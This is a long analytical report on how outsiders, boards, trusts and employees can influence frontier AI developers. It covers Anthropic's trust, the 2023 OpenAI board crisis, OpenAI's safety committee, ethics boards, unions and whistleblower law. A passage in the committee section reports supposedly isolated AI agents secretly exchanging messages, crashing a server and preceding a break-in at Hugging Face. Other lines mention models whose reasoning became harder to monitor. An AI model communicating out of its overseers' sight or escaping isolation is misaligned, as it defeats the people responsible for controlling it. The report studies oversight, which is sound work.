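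The trust should therefore become strongest after most of the founders have gone. Thezvi expects that to happen well after the period in which Anthropic thinks AI will overtake people. If so, the founders will make the most important decisions, with the trust as a partial check.

Anthropic has also planned for losing control of the Class T stock. If the stock's new holder had no duty to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions in the charter. The public cannot enforce those provisions under Delaware law, so they are a much weaker safeguard than a trust that can replace directors.

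### Guardians who give in and guardians who go too far

Most legal scholars who doubt such structures expect the guardians to give in to investors. Roberto Tallarita wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 2023 that even creative structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive, because AI companies need so much cash. A guardian can reject an investor's demand, but the company will need money again next year. Investors who pay in installments can withhold the next payment unless they get what they want.

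*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that employees paid in stock become "superstakeholders" who may care more about their company's value than about its mission. It concludes that a drift from social aims toward profit may be inevitable. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, and the board agreed to reinstate him within days.

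Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little but argue that they can also do too much. Nobody can pay a guardian according to how much humanity benefits, and investors cannot vote out a fully insulated guardian. Such a guardian may harm both the investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company known for its progressive politics. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the two agreed on a separate board whose independent directors chose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission" and integrity, while Unilever controlled operations and finance. For two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private.

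In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. They thought selling there conflicted with Ben & Jerry's mission. Several US states sold their Unilever investments, opponents organized boycotts, and an activist investor intervened. The directors and Unilever fought three legal cases, one of which was still going on in May 2026. During the dispute, Unilever's chief executive resigned and its market value fell by billions of dollars, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

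The directors also failed to end the sales. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, so the directors' attempt made the sales harder to stop. Unilever separated its ice cream business in 2025.

At OpenAI, the other example, the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive endangered the investors' money, and several safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI may have become less safe as a result. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI are the only companies they found with both fully insulated guardians and a mission that sharply conflicted with investors' interests, and both had a crisis. Fried and Reiter put Anthropic in a different category, because its stockholders can use a failsafe to end the trust and remove its directors.

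We cannot learn much from two cases about how often such guardians fail. If half of all such arrangements ended in a crisis, two failures out of two would still happen a quarter of the time. How long each one worked also matters. Ben & Jerry's lasted 21 years before its crisis, and OpenAI has had guardians and outside investors together for about seven. Two crises in 28 company-years is about 7% a year, which implies roughly a 30% chance of one within five years. That risk is serious, but less alarming than two failures out of two would suggest.

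The choice of cases affects the result too. Fried and Reiter exclude Novo Nordisk and Hershey, whose controlling foundation and trust have aims that fit well with profit, and Patagonia and Bosch, which have no outside investors. These exclusions are reasonable, but the remaining cases are the ones where conflict was most likely. A guardian who quietly talks a company out of something reckless is also harder to find than one who ends up in court.

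The crises happened, but it is less certain that they caused harm. Unilever owns many brands, and other setbacks could explain part of its fall in value. OpenAI was worth more than $80 billion before its crisis and about $500 billion two years later, so investors who stayed did very well. Some of the researchers might have left anyway. Fried discloses having served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

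Both sets of guardians used their formal powers and lost to people with more practical power. OpenAI's employees could leave together, and Unilever could give the licensee what it needed. Such cases are as consistent with guardians having too little power as with their having too much. A designer who wants guardians to succeed should worry about whether their decisions will hold and whether they will have staff and money when they act.

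A failsafe makes a reckless decision less likely, but it also makes trustees less willing to take a justified one. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this and don't claim to know whether society is better off with fully insulated guardians at OpenAI. They add that guardians at one or two companies may do little good anyway, because competitors will take the profitable opportunities those companies refuse. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause.

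### What outsiders can still do

Charter documents cost almost nothing to obtain. A blogger with no legal training obtained Anthropic's charter and answered a question that had troubled critics for months. Companies file charters with the state, but private agreements between investors, founders and trustees are often more informative about who would win a dispute. Anthropic's public offering revealed much of the rest of its structure, and journalists and researchers can now watch its filings for changes. If a company won't publish an agreement, they could ask it to let an independent lawyer read and report on it, as AI Lab Watch proposed.

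Testing documents for loopholes takes more skill. The same blogger worried at first that Anthropic could disempower the trust by rewriting the clause on board seats, then found another clause that seemed to prevent this, but admitted that a well-hidden loophole might go unnoticed. A corporate lawyer could check in a few weeks whether the current documents let the nominating committee reject the trust's candidates indefinitely, whether they let the board add seats, and exactly which votes would end the trust. If the answers are bad, publishing them would give trustees and employees specific changes to ask for. Anthropic could still refuse, and its founders have much less reason to give up power now than they did in 2021.

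Model terms for new companies avoid that problem. A commenter on the forum suggested offering cash prizes for the best designs and testing them first at organizations where less is at stake. Anthropic's experience suggests including terms such as published thresholds, deadlines for filling seats, and a deadlock-breaking process that the founders don't control. The terms should also let someone without a financial stake sue trustees who neglect the mission. Fried and Reiter expect few companies to choose fully insulated guardians after what happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, so companies are more likely to adopt terms with a failsafe. Requiring stockholders to vote twice, several months apart, would make it harder for them to abolish a trust during a dispute.

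Most companies that adopt such terms will never matter much to AI safety. But if 20 new AI companies adopt them and each has a 1% chance of becoming a leading developer, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. That could justify a few hundred thousand dollars of legal drafting if the terms survive later funding rounds. Drafters can improve the odds by focusing on senior researchers who leave large AI companies to start their own. Investors compete to fund these researchers and may accept terms from them that they would refuse from other founders.

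When the founders of an existing company are unwilling to share control, the remaining option is law. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen propose legally requiring AI companies to have a board safety committee. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, with two members as of October 2026, and OpenAI has one that can block a release, so merely requiring a committee would change little at either company. The requirement would do more at a developer that has no such committee, especially if the new committee received failed test results directly and could hire its own experts.

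Legislators would also have to decide who may serve on the committee. US stock exchanges require listed companies, even controlled ones, to have an audit committee of independent directors. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from its rule on nominating committees, which is how Anthropic could put its president on its nominating committee. If a safety committee law had the same exemption, a founder with most of the votes could fill the committee with executives at the companies where other independent checks are hardest to get.

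## Serving on boards and advising companies

A board seat gives an outsider a vote on a company's decisions and a right to ask for information. Such seats are scarce at AI companies, but in 2017 Open Philanthropy obtained one at OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group. The funder recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board.

### The 2017 grant

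OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a broader partnership, according to its *OpenAI general support* (2017). OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years to spend as it liked, while Karnofsky and one other director oversaw its safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He would press for research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and for early analysis of the policy problems advanced AI might cause.

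Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this involvement rather than from the money. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind best combined leading research with an explicit aim of building transformative AI, and that safety work would gain standing from being done at such organizations. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI might have far more influence than groups devoted only to reducing risk. Open Philanthropy accepted a small chance of success because the effect could be so large.

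Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI gained little from the money and a lot from the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI risk. At Forethought's rate, $30 million would pay for about 95 years of a specialist's work. The grant may also have sped up OpenAI's research, although OpenAI might have raised the money elsewhere.

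There is little public evidence of what the seat achieved. After Elon Musk left in 2018, OpenAI listed four directors, so Karnofsky had a quarter of the votes. In 2019, OpenAI moved its business into a company with outside investors but kept the nonprofit's board in full control of it. That was a significant protection, but Altman helped design it, and OpenAI might have chosen it without Karnofsky. Karnofsky may also have had influence in private.

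Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board also came with a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers at the time. When the Amodeis founded Anthropic in 2021, Karnofsky had close ties to a competitor of OpenAI. He left the board that year. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it. If Karnofsky's seat helped bring her onto the board, its largest effect may have been her vote to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.

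### Five days in November 2023

By then, Microsoft held 49% of OpenAI's business and had committed up to $13 billion to it. The nonprofit's directors still had full control. Their duty was to the mission of building safe AGI that benefits everyone, and they appear to have owed no duty to the investors. OpenAI had advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

The board had six members. Sam Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, did not work at OpenAI. Any four members could dismiss Altman.

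Fried and Reiter reconstruct what happened next. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and director. In a public statement, they accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft heard about the decision only minutes before the announcement. Brockman resigned in protest.

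Over the weekend, Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. Thrive had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion, so many employees also stood to lose money. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die, and one of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

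On Sunday the board stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team, along with colleagues from OpenAI.

This offer made it much easier for employees to threaten to leave together. On Monday, about 700 of the 770 signed a letter saying they would move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

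The board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive five days after dismissing him, though he did not rejoin the board until March 2024. D'Angelo kept his seat, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost theirs, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, later testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with AI safety.

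### What the former directors testified

Toner and McCauley gave their account in 2026 in recorded testimony that Musk's lawyers played at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, Toner said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was used to the company not informing directors.

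McCauley said she had been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's structure when she joined in 2018, because its designers meant it to resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she described lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behavior, and said senior leaders had brought their own concerns to the board. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud* reports that she also said the directors had little confidence that they knew enough to make informed decisions.

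Altman disputes this account. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered, "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but it ruled on Musk's claims, not on whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

### Bad structure or bad execution

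Fried and Reiter blame the structure for the crisis, which they doubt would have happened if people with money at risk had been able to appoint and replace the directors. Toner and McCauley also see a structural problem, but they argued in a 2024 article quoted by TIME that such strong profit incentives would make companies' self-regulation unenforceable, and that governments must step in.

The directors also made mistakes that the governance structure didn't cause. They had no permanent successor ready and had not secured the interim successor's support. Altman was popular with employees, and the directors gave them no evidence to justify removing him. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the directors had told almost nobody beforehand because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. Keeping the plan secret allowed them to hold the vote but left them without allies afterward.

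Structure does not seem to fully explain why the board lost. If the board had published a documented case for firing Altman, some of the 700 employees who threatened to leave might have waited, and a threat from half the staff would have been easier to resist. But even a well-prepared board might well have lost. Employees would still have held valuable shares, which gave them a financial interest in Altman's return, and Microsoft could still have hired them.

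Directors who may have to dismiss a chief executive can prepare with little effort. They can record problems as they occur, agree in advance on what they could publish, keep a successor in mind, and hire lawyers who do not work for management. Insisting on good information early also makes them less likely to need a surprise dismissal. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a nonprofit's board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from a chief executive and may properly dismiss one who is not advancing its mission.

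### Who sits on Anthropic's trust

Outsiders can also serve on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees for their knowledge of AI safety, national security and social enterprise. They were Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR grew; Jason Matheny, who ran RAND; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who led global health and development organizations; and Zach Robinson, who led Effective Ventures US, which supported effective altruist projects. TheWrap reported that at least two of the trustees had links to effective altruism.

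The trustees who knew most about AI left first, because of conflicts with their other work. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid a conflict with RAND's policy research. Christiano resigned before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024, and his seat was still empty at the end of May. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank in Washington, became a trustee in 2025.

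In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined the trust. Cuéllar is a former justice of California's Supreme Court, has served in three presidential administrations, and was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace at the time. The trust then consisted of Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar, with two places empty.

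Trustees with long public careers know how governments and large institutions work, and their reputations do not depend on Anthropic. Cuéllar also has some AI policy experience from co-leading California's working group on frontier models. Wide contacts also help the trustees find directors. Their choices include Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

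A safety researcher is better able to notice when a company's tests do not support its conclusions. None of the three trustees in January 2026 had that background, and this gap matters more now that the trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The trust could fill one of its vacant seats with a technical expert. If conflicts of interest keep ruling out the best candidates, it could hire an expert as an adviser instead.

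### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a standard method of training language models on human feedback. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the foundation and the company.

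Christiano was also a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute. He agreed to recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The government therefore lost some of his expertise as OpenAI gained it, and any estimate of what the OpenAI appointment achieves should include that loss.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He thought neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it acted well. He called his appointment neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge the company by behavior that outsiders could verify.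 That partly answers Hoffman's old objection that a respected outsider lends a company legitimacy, although OpenAI benefits from Christiano's name whatever he writes.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. In its 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI also promised the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

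Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend all meetings of its board and board committees, and he receives the same information its directors get about AI safety and security. These terms are better than the ones Toner and McCauley had, but he still depends on managers to tell the company's board about problems.

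Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the SSC had twice formally asked for model delays, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said he had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, considers this encouraging but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee used its powers. OpenAI has also not published its definition of "safety and security", which determines what the committee can block.

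The same update found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help the SSC, whose members all work part-time. The foundation could fix that, because the 2025 agreement requires the company to supply the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. Four full-time specialists would cost about $1.3 million a year at Forethought's rate, a trivial amount for OpenAI. Christiano and Kolter are in a good position to ask for them.

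The attack on Hugging Face shows why the committee needs staff who can look for problems themselves. By May 2026, one OpenAI team had noticed supposedly isolated AI agents exchanging messages but did not understand what this meant. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop. After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed such tests three days later, and the break-in followed. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier signs. Vetoing a release could not have helped, because the models were still in testing, but the committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models.

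Employees can bring problems to the committee directly if they feel safe doing so. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. They said in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They deny breaking the company's rules. Whether or not they did, fear among safety staff would deprive the committee of one of its few sources of information outside management.

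### Whether the committee is strong enough

The hopeful view is based mainly on the SSC's legal powers and Kolter's testimony. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), expected the committee to play a "pretty active role". *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from OpenAI's critics at Not For Private Gain, says the outcome is still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the company's first plan, largely because of the new safety powers. Christiano's appointment adds a director who understands the technical evidence and has publicly called the risk unacceptable.

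Skeptics point to the makeup of the foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, reports that all of the foundation's 11 directors except Christiano and Kolter also sit on the company's board. The 2025 agreement required the foundation to have a second director from outside the company's board within a year, and it appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, amid an uproar over the Hugging Face attack. Two other recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested dangerous models "without proper oversight", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

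*OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the SSC had the final say on Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. OpenAI also says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage (The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). It is unclear whether the committee asked for the pause. If it did, making that public would provide the strongest evidence yet that the committee can restrain the company. For now, the skeptics are right that its independence is largely unproven, but it can claim two formal delays, while most outside advisers can claim none.

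### Ethics boards

Many companies prefer advisers who have no vote. In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

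Google had appointed the members without winning over its staff, and the council had no powers that might have made it worth defending. Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier set out a more careful approach in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). They divide the design into five choices: what the board is responsible for, its legal form, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it has. They do not recommend a single model.

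Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta set up a separate trust, initially with $130 million, to pay for the board and its staff. It agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its broader policy recommendations. A similar board at an AI company could have binding power over a narrow question, such as whether the evidence for a model's safety is complete enough for release, and advise on everything else.

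### When advice has changed a decision

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, followed its AI ethics board's advice in one case and went against it in another. In 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable or fair enough. Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. In 2022, the board voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for use in schools. Within days, nine of the board's 12 members had resigned and Axon had paused the project.

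The same company followed its board's advice once and ignored it once, so the existence of a board does not explain the difference. These cases and Anthropic's use of outside lawyers suggest that advice is more likely to work under certain conditions:

- The company asks before it has committed itself. Axon had no face recognition cameras on sale in 2019, and Anthropic consulted lawyers while it was still designing its trust.
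- Someone in charge already wants the result. Anthropic's founders wanted to limit investors' power, whereas Axon's chief executive wanted the drones.
- The advice is specific and public, so that people outside can see whether the company follows it.
- The advisers can make it costly to ignore them. Axon's board did so by resigning, but it could do that only once.

Risk management consultants usually meet the second condition, because a company that hires them wants advice. They could help a developer set up an internal audit unit or rehearse reporting a failed safety test to the board. Experienced advisers are expensive. Schizer charges $1,500 an hour for consulting, so the yearly cost of one Forethought researcher would buy about 211 hours of his time, or roughly five weeks. Hiring such an adviser can still be good value if the company has already decided to act and needs only a workable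 design.

The drawback is that managers choose the consultant, set the questions and can keep the answers confidential. Like grantees, consultants may soften their conclusions to keep a client. The work is more useful to outsiders if the contract lets the consultant report directly to the board and publish at least a summary. Consultants who cannot get those terms could instead offer to help the SSC or Anthropic's trustees, both of which may lack the staff to use their powers well.

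## What employees can do from inside and by leaving

Directors and outside advisers learn most of what they know about a company from its managers, but researchers and engineers see failed tests and strange model behavior themselves. The company also can't build its next model without them. That gives them a kind of power few outsiders have, though it may not last.

### Where staff leverage comes from

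Few people can train a leading AI model, and companies compete hard to hire them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* puts the value of a good AI researcher in the tens of millions of dollars. It argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave, their company would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it. OpenAI's employees showed this leverage in November 2023, when their threat to leave brought Altman back.

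*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warns that stock can turn that power toward profit, and many of those employees were about to sell shares. Money can also settle a dispute over principle. In 2017, DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google because they worried about what it would do with their inventions. According to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

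Confidentiality terms stop people from using what they know. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. The company backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). One refusal and some news stories were enough, probably because OpenAI gave up little by conceding and its position was embarrassing to defend.

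Automation is a harder problem because, as Lovely points out, AI researchers are working to make themselves obsolete and will lose their leverage before everyone else does. According to Astral Codex Ten, this could begin in 2027. Staff who win a promise now may be unable to enforce it in three years, so they should ask for things that don't depend on their future bargaining power, such as a charter amendment or a contract with an outside evaluator.

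### Taking a safety job

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 illustrate what employees can do from inside a company and how abruptly they can lose their jobs. Tomek Korbak investigated why the written reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor, and was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Jasmine Wang co-led the work on safety cases. Mikita Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, and says that board members and senior executives knew about this effort.

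OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak and colleagues reply that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while they carried it out. They also deny leaking the news that OpenAI was exploring model designs that are harder to monitor, and say the leak damaged their own efforts to limit such designs.

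OpenAI would probably have found someone else to work with METR. Balesni would have been harder to replace as a negotiator, because his negotiations required the trust of people at several companies, detailed knowledge of one, and constant contact with outsiders. That contact made him vulnerable. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. A written rule would protect their successors better than the informal norms they had relied on.

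### Letters and unions

Staff letters have become more common since Google's employees forced the company out of Project Maven, but only one of the later letters described below got the answer its signers wanted from their employers.

| Date | Demand | Signers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google should leave Project Maven | More than 3,000 at Google | Google did not renew the contract |
| Early 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing | About 1,000 at the two companies | Both companies signed Pentagon deals |
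| April 2026 | Google should refuse all classified military work | More than 600 at Google | Google agreed to classified work for "any lawful use" |
| July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development | More than 1,200 at several companies | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter |

Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* quotes a warning from the signers of the early 2026 letter that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. Anthropic had just refused similar terms, and the Trump administration had labeled it a supply chain risk. Google's executives stood to lose a contract in 2018, but their successors could expect to lose the government's goodwill as well, and a letter gave them nothing to offset that loss.

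Even the victory over Maven did not last. According to Lovely, Palantir took over the work, and Maven later became the Pentagon's route for using Anthropic's AI in classified settings. In early 2025, less than seven years after publishing its AI principles following the protest, Google dropped the part that ruled out applications likely to cause harm. Google had also fired 50 employees in 2024 for protesting against a contract with the Israeli government, so people who signed in 2026 were taking a larger risk than the Maven protesters had, for a smaller chance of success.

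The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), attracted far more senior people. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and about a third of the signers worked at OpenAI. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, explains that people could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether to slow down yet, since the letter asked only for preparation. It also addressed the government and required no employer to give anything up, so we can learn little from the endorsements about what staff can get from a company. But the letter let researchers at rival companies see how many of the others shared their fears.

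A union could follow a letter with a strike. US law protects "concerted activity", which can mean as little as two employees acting together over their working conditions. An employer may not fire them for organizing or for planning demands. Astral Codex Ten argues that many safety demands qualify, including demands about whistleblower protection, the size of safety teams, and the automation of researchers' own jobs. Employees who strike over something unrelated to their working conditions lose this protection, but firing many top researchers at once would still hurt the company.

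Unions might also help companies slow down together, which antitrust law discourages. Suppose OpenAI's managers say they must build a model whose reasoning is hard to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise build it first. OpenAI's organized staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would refuse to build it too. If both groups refused, neither company would need to worry that the other would build it first. The blog acknowledges that this may be legally borderline, especially if executives quietly arranged it. The refusals also wouldn't stop Meta or a Chinese developer from building the model.

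Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain have gone furthest. According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), they voted to unionize in spring 2026, and in December they were preparing for a vote that could give the union the right to negotiate for 1,200 people in London. They want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Sofia Liguori, who helped organize them, resigned in October over Google's military work and concluded that petitions had not been enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

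Most of the industry is far from that. Andrias notes in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that only 1.3% of workers in US professional and technical services belong to a union. The London staff are organizing mainly over military uses of AI, and a union formed for that purpose might not strike over a failed safety test.

### Reporting a danger

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to be more open and to accept criticism from their staff. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law, but the dangers the signatories feared were not illegal. The letter did not bind any company, but California partly addressed these concerns in SB 53 the following year.

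SB 53's whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026. They protect "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Employees who have reasonable cause to believe what they report are protected even if they turn out to be wrong.

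A developer may not retaliate against someone for making such a report or use a contract to prevent one. It must tell covered employees about their rights and give them an anonymous way to report internally. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* explains that once the employee has shown a violation, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for what it did. The court can order the company to stop retaliating, and that order stays in force during an appeal. The company may also have to pay the employee's legal fees.

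Critics think late amendments ruined the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that they narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The gaps are easy to see if one applies the law to recent disputes:

- A researcher who trains models and notices something alarming may not count as a covered employee, because managing safety risks is not part of the job.
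- OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company says it fired her for sexual discrimination, which she denies. Her concerns would probably fall short of the catastrophic threshold.
- Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably were covered employees. But the law does not list journalists or outside safety groups among the people who may receive a report, so it would protect them only if OpenAI had punished them for a report to someone on the list.

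No public lawsuit appears to have used SB 53's whistleblower rules. The closest is Devin Kim's suit against xAI, filed in June 2026 under other California law. Kim claims that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, rejected safety measures that Musk expected, and fired him in September 2025 just before he was due to brief the company's leaders on safety. The firing took place more than three months before SB 53 took effect. Kim now leads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. The lack of cases is weak evidence about whether the rules work, because they are less than a year old and there would be no court record if they deterred a company from retaliating.

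The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close several of the gaps. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job, and protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger without requiring a minimum number of deaths. It would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. Unlike the US program for reporting securities fraud, it would not offer whistleblowers a reward.

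Grassley tried to pass the AI whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. If the amendment fails, supporters will need to reintroduce the whistleblower bill in the new Congress in January. Democrats will control both houses of that Congress, and many of them have promised to investigate technology companies. The bill has supporters in both parties, so it is one of the more realistic things for an outside group to lobby for.

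### Resigning in public

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He wanted a coordinated slowdown, perhaps including a temporary ban on improving models, and urged other researchers to call for different conditions. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts.

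Colleagues who had kept quiet began to speak up. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar statements and that staff urged executives to pause development. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. The same day, Altman promised independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access to OpenAI.

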